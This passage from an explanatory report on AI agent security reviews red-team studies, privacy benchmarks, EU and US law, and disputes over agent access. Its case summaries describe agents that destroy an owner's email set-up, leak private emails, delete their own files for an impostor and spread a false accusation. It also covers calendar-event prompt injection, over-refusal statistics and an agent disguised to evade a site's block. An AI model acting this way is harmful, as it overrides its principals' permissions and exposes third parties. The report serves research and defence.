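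Such a study would need many attempts because success rates vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 1% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 770 attempts per model in each setting. Six models in five settings would take about 23,000 attempts. Software can make that many, but receptionists can't review them all. To test human review, researchers could use the permission study's method of slipping an occasional fake request into ordinary work. Staff would need to consent to the study, and approving a fake request should cause no real harm.

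The choice of settings would matter as much as the number of attempts. In the same calculation for Anthropic's three scenarios, the scenario accounts for 49% of the variation in the rates, the model for 21%, and the pairing of model and scenario, combined with chance, for 30%. Without the Hugging Face scenario, where every model scored zero, the scenario's share falls below 2%. A provider or critic who picked the settings could therefore largely determine the result, so the researchers should draw the settings at random from a list of actual deployments.

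## Whose instructions should an AI agent follow when interests conflict?

An attack on an agent succeeds when someone gets it to do something it should not do. If many people can message the agent, what it should do depends on who is asking. For example, whether the clinic's assistant should move an appointment depends on who requests the change.

Computer systems usually handle conflicting interests through access control, a set of rules about who may do what with which resource. A hospital's database might let nurses read a chart but let only doctors change it. The database checks which account sent a request, so persuasion makes no difference. An agent weakens this protection because it often acts with its owner's permissions, no matter who is writing to it. A stranger who can't open the owner's mailbox can ask the agent to open it, and if the agent complies, the mail server will accept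 its login as valid. The stranger's request also arrives in ordinary language, mixed in with requests from the owner and other agents, so the model has to work out whose to follow.

### The Agents of Chaos study

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which 20 AI researchers tried to break a group of working agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine under OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. It had an email account and access to a shared server on the chat platform Discord, and it could run commands on its machine and rewrite its own instruction files. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, and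 everyone else was a non-owner.

In Case 1, a researcher called Natalie asked Ash, her colleague Chris's agent, to keep a fictional password secret. The agent agreed, but revealed on a public Discord channel that a secret existed. Natalie then asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails, and as she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account and asked her to confirm. After she did, the agent wiped its local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Chris had to reinstall the email software, and he could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website.

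Case 2 tested whether agents obey people who have no authority over them. Two agents, Doug and Mira, ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher, Natalie, and complied with most of her requests that did not look harmful. Another researcher, Aditya, obtained more from a third agent, Ash. He accused Ash of breaching privacy, said time was running out and asked for a list of all emails since the previous day. Ash gave him 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, mostly of emails that had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent him the text of nine unrelated emails.

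For Case 3, the researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the emails of Jarvis's owner, a fictional designer called Danny. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number, but handed over everything, including the number, when asked for the whole email.

The other eight cases vary more:

| Case | Agents (model) | What happened |
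|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ash and Flux (Kimi) | A researcher told each agent to answer the other, and they exchanged messages for at least nine days. |
| 5 | Doug and Mira (Claude) | A researcher sent large attachments until the owner's email server stopped working. |
| 6 | Quinn (Kimi) | The model provider's service cut off answers about Hong Kong politics and about censorship in language models. |
| 7 | Ash (Kimi) | The agent had published researchers' names without consent. One of them used this to extract larger and larger concessions, including a promise to leave the server. |
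| 8 | Ash (Kimi) | A researcher adopted the owner's display name in a new private chat and got the agent to delete its memory and instruction files. |
| 9 | Doug and Mira (Claude) | Doug taught Mira to download research papers, and together they adapted the method to Mira's machine. |
| 10 | Ash (Kimi) | A researcher persuaded the agent to adopt a "constitution" that the researcher could still edit, then used it to have people removed from the chat server. |
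| 11 | Ash (Kimi) | A researcher posing as the owner got the agent to email a made-up accusation against a named person to its contacts. |

Case 9 is mostly a success, and Case 11 took place after the two weeks had ended.

The agents also resisted some attacks, and generally did better against requests that looked like hacking than against those that looked like errands. One decoded a disguised message, recognised it as an attempt to spread malicious instructions and refused to publish it. It also rejected instructions hidden in an image and more than a dozen messages with fake administrator tags. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and Jarvis would not alter stored emails, though it was technically able to. Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. But they checked the story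 by asking that account, which a real impostor would have controlled. Doug also warned Mira that a request to move a file looked like manipulation, but Mira had already complied.

This shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, and they left out some unsuccessful attempts. They also describe the system as early in its development. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents had far more access than a careful owner would grant. The study also doesn't show whether Kimi or Claude is safer, because the researchers tried different things on different agents, and seven of the 11 cases involve Ash.

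### What the agents lacked

Shapira and colleagues' main diagnosis is that the agents had no *stakeholder model*, a coherent representation of whom an agent serves, whom it is dealing with, whom its actions might affect and what it owes each of them. They argue that an agent without one tends to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. They add that the agents could not recognise when a task exceeded their competence and did not keep track of which channels other people could read.

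One analysis distinguishes contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. It classifies the lack of a private workspace as contingent, but prompt injection as fundamental because a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. It concedes that some problems are both contingent and fundamental.

"Fundamental" seems right for the model but too strong for the whole AI system. Discord gives every user a permanent ID. In Case 8, Ash used this ID to spot the researcher's false display name in a channel the researcher had already used. The false name worked only in a new chat, where Ash relied on it. Ordinary software could compare the sender's ID with the owner's before the model receives the message. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions, but warn that identity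 is harder to verify when an agent works across many platforms.

Similarly, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a source an agent reads can inform the agent's actions without having authority to change its permissions. For example, a company directory may supply the address of a contact the agent is already allowed to write to. Following an instruction in a document to copy in somebody else would require a new permission, which only a designated person should grant. If software outside the model enforces this rule, the model can misread the document without sending anything to the wrong person.

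No direct replication of the study appears to have been published. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 other incidents in which agents caused harm or helped an attacker, but excluded research prototypes like those in the study. They paired each replication with a control that lacked only the supposed cause. In one incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The agent in the replication has software tests that use the live database, while the tests in the control use a temporary one. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

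Newer models have therefore not made agents reliable, but a stakeholder model would address only part of the problem. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as the shared database. The incidents come from public reports, so they exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

### Judging a flow of information

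The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, evaluates whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting, whereas access control usually determines whether someone may open a file. The theory describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the condition under which it passes. For example, a doctor can properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist who is treating her, but should not send it to the patient's employer.

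In Case 3, Danny emailed a bank account number to a shop to request a refund for some shoes, and Jarvis later gave that email to Aditya.

| Parameter | Danny's refund request | Jarvis's reply to Aditya |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Danny | Jarvis |
| Recipient | The shop | A stranger |
| Subject | Danny | Danny |
| Type of information | Bank account number | Bank account number |
| Condition | The shop needs it to pay him | The stranger says he has a deadline |

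The number is equally sensitive in both flows, but only the shop had a reason to receive it. By the theory, part of the original email is also questionable, because a shop does not need a Social Security number to refund a pair of shoes.

It also explains what was wrong with Jarvis's refusal. Granting either request, for the number or for the email that contains it, would send the same information about the same person to the same stranger on the same terms. All five parameters match, so Jarvis should have given both requests the same answer. Its different answers suggest that it was responding to the wording.

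Another leaked email contained a personal secret of Natalie's. Danny could have agreed to share his own bank details, but it is much less clear that he could have agreed to share her secret. Access control based only on who owns the mailbox would miss this difference.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls contextual integrity the de facto standard framework for reasoning about such expectations. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports disagreement over whether to revise, supplement or replace the framework for agents, because the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance.

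### Permissions built on contextual integrity

One approach leaves the judgement to the model and tries to improve it. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models leaked less when prompted to reason about contextual integrity before answering, but became somewhat less helpful. Training them to reason this way reduced leaks further and preserved or improved their helpfulness. Plain rules have a limited effect. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents passed on details they should have withheld in 20 of 30 sessions (66.7%) when they had no visible rule against it. The strictest wording of the rule cut the rate to 26.7%.

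Later agents still have the weakness that Case 3 exposed. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks in applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding software to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. In one example, an agent running GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background check in an update about a job candidate, although the hiring manager did not need it.

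The agents protected obviously sensitive information better than information whose sensitivity depends on context. They leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time and Social Security numbers 29.4%, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. Language models also made many of the judgements about what counted as a leak, partly by playing people with different attitudes to privacy.

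*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) takes the decision away from the model. The person or body responsible for the policy gives each document labels for its sensitivity, its subject and the roles that may receive it. An ordinary program, the gate, then checks the requester's role. For sensitive documents, it also checks whether the requester has a recorded relationship with the subject, so a doctor cannot open the chart of another doctor's patient. The gate refuses by default and never reads the wording of the request. With such a gate, Jarvis could not have leaked the refund email, because it would never have received the email while working for Aditya.

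Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on every pairing of 105 invented documents, mostly of the kind a clinic might hold, with 24 invented people. The gate followed its policy in all 2,520 cases. This shows that the program works as written, but not that the policy is good.

The results were much worse when language models wrote the labels. The models judged a document's sensitivity correctly 78% to 86% of the time, but one model reproduced the list of permitted recipients for only 23% of documents. Part of that gap may reflect Thornton and colleagues' own choices about who should have access. Those choices can't explain why between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed when models labelled the same documents five times with the same request. In a separate test on court cases under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, the most accurate set-up was right 87.8% of the time but allowed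 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

The gate handles the fifth parameter, the condition of a flow, least well because it uses the requester's role and relationship as a proxy instead of checking the condition separately. A billing clerk with access to a patient's invoice can therefore get it whether she is preparing a claim or looking up a neighbour. Thornton and colleagues also assume that the system has already verified everyone's identity and that everyone acts in good faith.

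Owners may not be good at writing the policy an agent follows. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote themselves stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a program to predict which permissions a user would grant. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence predictions. Such a program learns what users want, which may not be fair to the people they correspond with.

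### Four rules for conflicting instructions

Case 1 is a good test for rules about conflicts because the agent had to consider both Natalie, who wanted her password kept secret, and Chris, who needed his agent's email to work.

If the owner's interests come first, the agent should not have reset the email. This rule quickly settled Case 7, in which Ash had promised to leave the server and its owner, Chris, told it to stay. But the rule does not protect Natalie. If Chris asks for the password, the agent has to tell him, so it should have warned her at the start that it could not keep secrets from its owner. The rule also gives people more to gain by impersonating the owner, as the researcher did in Case 11.

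Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on loyalty to the client they represent. In a typical task, the agent sells a car for someone while a buyer presses it to reveal the seller's lowest price. An agent could fail by leaking information, conceding too much or refusing its client's reasonable requests. Nine models failed in at most 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, refusing legitimate requests in 67% of runs and leaking information in 3%. Adding a prompt with seven ranked rules reduced one of these two kinds of failure but increased the other, as did training smaller models in a separate experiment.

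Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates for its customers by phone, so he has a commercial reason to treat loyalty as the goal. But even this benchmark limits loyalty. An agent representing a witness fails if it names the other witnesses, even though this does not harm its client.

Putting the model provider's limits first would stop owners from using agents for some kinds of harm. It would have done little in Case 1, since resetting an email account is not forbidden content. A provider could require the owner's approval for anything irreversible, but the protection would then come from the owner's decision. Providers also have their own interests. In Case 6, a researcher asked Quinn about a news story and got an unexplained error because the provider's service had cut off the answer.

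Requiring consent from everyone affected works better here. Chris had not agreed to lose the email set-up, so the agent should have left it alone. Natalie had not agreed to publicity, so it should have kept quiet about the password. But this rule gives everyone a veto. Natalie wanted the message deleted, and if Chris had wanted to keep it, either choice would have overridden one of them. It can also be hard to know who is affected. The reset, for example, also disrupted the agent's correspondence with other people.

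The agent could also have refused and referred the matter to a human. It did ask for confirmation before the reset, but it asked Natalie. A referral helps only if it reaches the person who stands to lose something, in this case Chris, who would presumably have said no. Wang and colleagues found that asking the user to confirm prevented all harm in the incidents they tested. Confirmation would probably work less well in everyday use, since the testers in Anthropic's permission study rejected so few dangerous commands.

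For Case 1, a combination of these rules is enough. The agent should not promise to keep secrets from its owner, and it should not destroy anything of his without his approval. It should also tell Natalie to change her password, as Shapira and colleagues suggest. Once she does, the old password is useless, which resolves most of the conflict.

### Conflicts that remain when everyone is identified

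Reliable identification would have prevented Cases 8 and 11, in which a researcher posed as the owner. In Cases 1 to 3, Natalie and Aditya never claimed to be the owner, so the agents also needed limits on what a known non-owner could ask for. Identity checks combined with these limits would have prevented most of the damage in Cases 2 and 3.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how well models apply such limits. They gave 26 models requests from several simulated users and always told the model who each user was and how much authority they had. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. Some models also got worse at protecting private information during long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds.

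Models again often scored well on privacy by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on helping users who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 98.1 on privacy and 92.9 on helping those users. Li and Shi see the trade-off between leaking and refusing as a structural limit, but this result suggests that better models can at least reduce it. The two studies used different tasks, and Li and Shi did not test GLM-5.3.

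Even a perfect score would show only that a model had applied the ranking it was given. Yang and colleagues describe the agent's problem as choosing, from the actions a policy permits, the action *a* that maximises

*w*_1*U*_1(*a*) + *w*_2*U*_2(*a*) + … + *w*_N*U*_N(*a*)

Here *U*_i(*a*) is how good action *a* is for user *i*, and *w*_i is the weight given to that user's interests. The weights come from outside the model.

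The weights an agent gives to different people's interests sometimes hardly matter. Suppose resetting the email in Case 1 would benefit Natalie by 2 and harm Chris by 10. The agent should do it only if her interests count more than five times as much as his. Now suppose a clinic's insurer asks for a patient's full file to check a claim, and the patient has asked the assistant not to send her therapy notes. If sending them would benefit the insurer by 4 and harm her by 5, the agent should withhold them at equal weights but send them if the insurer's interests count more than 1.25 times as much as hers. These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure such benefits and harms, but a small change in the weights can reverse the answer even when nobody has lied about who they are.

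Missing rules cause similar trouble. In an experiment from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), several agents tried to schedule a meeting while one kept making excuses for the person it represented. The meeting often slipped past the intended week because nobody had specified how many people were enough to go ahead or who could postpone it. Knowing whose agent was stalling would not have supplied those rules. When a user has authorised an agent but a website it visits objects, the dispute is partly a matter of law, and knowing whose agent it is does not settle it either.

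In the clinic, the available rules conflict over whether the assistant should send the therapy notes to the insurer. An owner-first rule probably favours sending them, because the clinic owns the assistant and wants the insurer to pay, while a rule based on the patient's consent favours withholding them. The model provider's limits may not cover the case, and if the assistant refers it to the receptionist, she may have no authority to decide. The right question, which comes from contextual integrity, is whether the norms of medical billing allow this flow, but someone has to say what those norms are.

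Yang and colleagues call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They think authority in real deployments should come from explicit policies that others can audit, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions. The clinic could find out what its patients and the insurer expect before it installs the assistant. If the patients and the insurer still disagree, the clinic will have to give the assistant a rule that one of them opposes, and the patient will need someone other than the assistant to hear her objection.

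## How law defines attackers, vulnerabilities and permitted testing

Legislators and courts set parts of an AI system's threat model for its owner. They determine who counts as an intruder, which weaknesses somebody has to fix, and who may look for them. Although the clinic can choose how its assistant answers the insurer, legislators and courts decide which strangers commit a crime by writing to the assistant.

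### The attacker in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties short of a ban on high-risk systems, such as software employers use to screen job applicants or police use to identify people in video footage. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires them to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That paragraph lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a ready-made component used in training), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in Article 15 and classifies six as addressing AI-specific risks.

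Providers must choose measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. This wording supports the view that security depends on the deployment setting, but it gives testers little guidance. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Act does not specify robustness well enough, and it remains unclear how much detail the planned technical standards will add. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in the next, which roughly matches the distinction Lin and colleagues make between safety and security.

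A duty to prevent disruptions mostly protects those who rely on the system working. In the city square with the facial recognition cameras, a protester whose clothing confuses the software is a third party feeding it adversarial examples. If the system is high-risk, its provider has to defend it against her, just as it would have to defend the training data against artists' poisoned pictures. The police force is the *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. If officers use the cameras to compile a list of protesters, the system works as intended and no third party has altered anything.

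Other articles of the Act do restrict deployers. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions and assign people to oversee the system. Police generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative body to search recorded footage for a suspect. Article 5 bans some uses outright. The officers' list may therefore be illegal, but it would not be a cybersecurity failure, so a provider testing for compliance with Article 15(5) has no reason to test for it.

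Article 15 is less clear about authorised users, because its wording refers to "unauthorised third parties". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets robustness under the article as covering both users and third parties who deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards. This reading is sensible, since security engineers have long counted malicious employees among their adversaries.

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

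| | Article 15(5) | Article 55(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Object of protection | A high-risk AI system | A general-purpose model with systemic risk, and its physical infrastructure |
| Party with the duty | Provider of the system | Provider of the model |
| Adversary | Unauthorised third parties | Not stated in the article |
| Required level | Appropriate to the circumstances and risks | "Adequate" |
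| Start date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and set the two start dates for Article 15. The earlier date applies to systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring and policing, and the later one to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

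*Regulating AI Agents* describes the difference as a shift from protecting the model, for example against theft or copying, to making the deployed system resist manipulation. Article 55 does not specify an adversary, but under the code of practice for general-purpose models, providers should state which threat actors their security is meant to stop, including insiders. A provider's own engineer is therefore an expected adversary under the code, while Article 15(5) mentions only outsiders.

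These duties probably do not cover the clinic's assistant. The model provider could comply fully with Article 55 and keep the weights from being stolen, and the assistant could still send a patient's appointment to someone who forged her email. Article 15 would not help, because the Act's high-risk list includes sorting emergency patients by urgency but not booking appointments. In Europe the patient would have to rely on data protection law, which requires the clinic itself to keep her information secure against both outsiders and staff.

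### Permission in US computer crime law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information by doing so. A company that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000. Nearly any computer on the internet counts as protected, so most disputes are about the words "access" and "authorisation".

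US courts have read anti-hacking law narrowly in recent years. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that under *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to her, not by misusing information she may open. Suppose a billing clerk at an American clinic looks up her neighbour's invoice in a system she uses every day. She has violated the norms under which the neighbour shared the information, and perhaps health privacy law, but she has not exceeded authorised access under *Van Buren*.

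Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, define authorisation for websites. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the court held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, it held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had given permission. This seemed to mean that a website's refusal outweighs a user's consent.

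When *hiQ* went back to the lower court, the judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent injunction. Conduct that is lawful under the hacking statute can still breach a contract.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional shopping assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon forbids this, although the user permits it.

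*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account of the dispute. Amazon first objected in November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through accounts that it managed itself, and Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed that Comet's assistant was operating in its store but was identified as the Google Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant openly and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

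The letter's security reasons are that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details, and that reporters had described prompt injection attacks that turned Comet against its own users. Its commercial reasons are that the assistant may not pick the best price or delivery method and doesn't offer customers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to block its users because agents don't see Amazon's advertisements. Amazon claimed to be protecting customers' data, while Perplexity claimed to be protecting their choice of tools.

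Perplexity's concealment of its assistant is the weakest part of its case. Identifying the assistant would not in itself have harmed shoppers, but it would have let Amazon block the assistant. Perplexity's objection to transparency was therefore an objection to letting Amazon decide whether to allow it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and, relying on *Power Ventures*, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She held that the assistant lacked Amazon's authorisation even if the user had permitted the access, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold during the appeal.

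The appeal judges had difficulty applying a 1986 statute to the case. One asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Another, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers, and said much depended on the right analogy, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

On 4 August 2026 the court chose a different analogy and lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which went roughly like this:

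1. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions to the assistant, but never contact Amazon directly.
3. The statute punishes a person who gains access, and the assistant is a tool, however advanced it is.
4. So the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The court added that judges should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were an intruder, its users might be criminally liable for helping it gain access. Judge Milan Smith also wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

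The two courts disagreed about less than it appears, because the appeals court never reached the question that decided the case for Judge Chesney.

| Question | District court, March 2026 | Ninth Circuit, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accessed Amazon's computers? | Perplexity | The user |
| Does the user's permission override Amazon's refusal? | No | Not decided |
| Was Perplexity likely to have broken the hacking law? | Yes | No |
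| May Amazon restrict agents through its terms of service? | Not the basis of the ruling | Yes, for its users |

The conflict between user and site therefore remains, and has moved into contract law. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman describes the dilemma and expects no easy answer. If every website can forbid whatever it likes, people risk liability for ordinary browsing unless they check their permission to visit each site. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and site owners need some power to exclude hostile visitors, though they will also claim more of it than they need.

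Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on the evening of 20 September, and the next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says need consent from the restaurants they take orders for.

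Perplexity then asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November 2026, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The court has since dropped some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, published 1 December). If the assistant on those devices works through Perplexity's servers, the appeals court's reason for clearing the company would not apply there.

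A criminal who hides instructions in an email never contacts the clinic's patient database. The clinic's assistant opens the records, using the clinic's login. Under the second and third steps of the court's reasoning in the August ruling, the criminal might argue that he accessed nothing. A court would probably reject this, because Comet's users had asked for its help and the clinic never asked for the criminal's. The Ninth Circuit also limited its decision to the facts before it. But the statute was aimed at people who break in themselves, and prompt injection works by getting an authorised party to act.

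### Who may look for weaknesses

The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broader reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. A broad reading matters for research as well as shopping, because someone who tests a chatbot for flaws often does what an attacker would do, against the wishes of the company that runs it.

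A researcher's first obstacle to testing an AI system is usually the company's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards. The company can enforce them by closing the researcher's account, which ends the study even if nobody sues. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments by AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such research. Independent reviewers could approve researchers in advance, or a fair appeals process could restore suspended accounts.

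The second commitment is needed because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who has lost access. Longpre and colleagues also object that some companies with safe harbours reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. The commitments they propose are voluntary, so they apply only to companies that adopt them, and those companies keep some of that discretion unless outsiders do the reviewing.

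Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether the policy covers someone who tests a hiring model and finds that it marks down women, because that bias is harmful but may not be a security flaw.

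US copyright law distinguishes more explicitly between security research and research on harmful AI outputs. Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, the Librarian renewed an exemption for good-faith security research but refused researchers' request for a new one to study bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI.

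The Copyright Office found that an exemption from Section 1201 would not remove the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts, because these came from companies' control over their own online services. It did not dispute the value of the research. The Office's reasoning is fairly convincing about hosted chatbots and strengthens the case for a technical safe harbour. Exemptions last three years, so researchers can try again in the round due in 2027.

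British law presents a harder problem because making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the purpose. A developer testing whether its image model can produce them would commit the offence if the model did so. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to do this testing under strict conditions.

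The British proposal would protect approved testers from criminal prosecution, which a company's safe harbour can't do. It would also restrict testing to a few approved bodies. That restriction seems right for this material, because an open exception would give offenders an excuse. A similar restriction for hiring models would exclude many of the people with the most reason to test them.

### Who decides that a flaw is a vulnerability

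Finding a weakness does not oblige anyone to repair it. As quoted by Spring and colleagues, the 2020 rules of the CVE programme, which identifies known vulnerabilities, deliberately did not define "vulnerability" strictly. If a product's owner considers an issue a vulnerability, everyone else in the programme must accept it as one. About 120 organisations, called numbering authorities, assign the identifiers. If one of them finds that an issue violates the product's security policy, it *should* treat the issue as a vulnerability. If an outsider reports a harmful flaw, the authority *may* do so.

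The owner's agreement is therefore binding, whereas an outsider's report is only a request. The label affects which weaknesses get patched. US security rules tell civilian federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and Spring and colleagues explain that people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE identifier for every entry. Commercial scanners work in much the same way, so a weakness without an identifier may stay open because no software reports it.

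In February 2026, the security company LayerX described an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Anthropic's Claude to other programs on a user's computer. The attacker puts instructions in a calendar event. When the user asks Claude to check her calendar and take care of what it finds, Claude may follow the attacker's instructions and use a second extension to download and run malicious code. LayerX gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, but Anthropic declined to fix it, saying it fell outside the company's current threat model.

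Anthropic argues that users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them. It also argues that each extension works as intended and that a tool for running commands is dangerous by nature. LayerX, which sells security products and so benefits from attention to such flaws, answers that a user who connects her calendar has not agreed to let anyone who sends her an invitation run programs on her machine. In its view, the fault is that Claude passes text from a low-risk source to a high-risk tool without a barrier between them.

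LayerX has the stronger case under the CERT Coordination Center's broad definition, because the flaw comes from an interaction between systems and very few people would knowingly accept a policy that lets a calendar invitation run code. But Anthropic can cite the CVE rule that a shared protocol does not count as vulnerable if there is a secure way to use it. Here, a user can do that by leaving out the extension that runs commands.

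If the flaw belongs to the user's configuration, it resembles misconfigured file permissions, which normally get no identifier, as Spring and colleagues point out. Then no vendor has to repair it and no scanner warns about it. A company with a security team may cope with that, but the clinic's receptionist would have to know that two add-ons, each harmless in her experience, are dangerous together.

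### Whether law only labels what is already there

An engineer might object that none of this changes a system's security. A judge's opinion doesn't affect whether Eve can forge Alice's keyed code or whether a calendar event can run code on someone's computer. On this view, courts and numbering authorities name facts that testers could have established without them.

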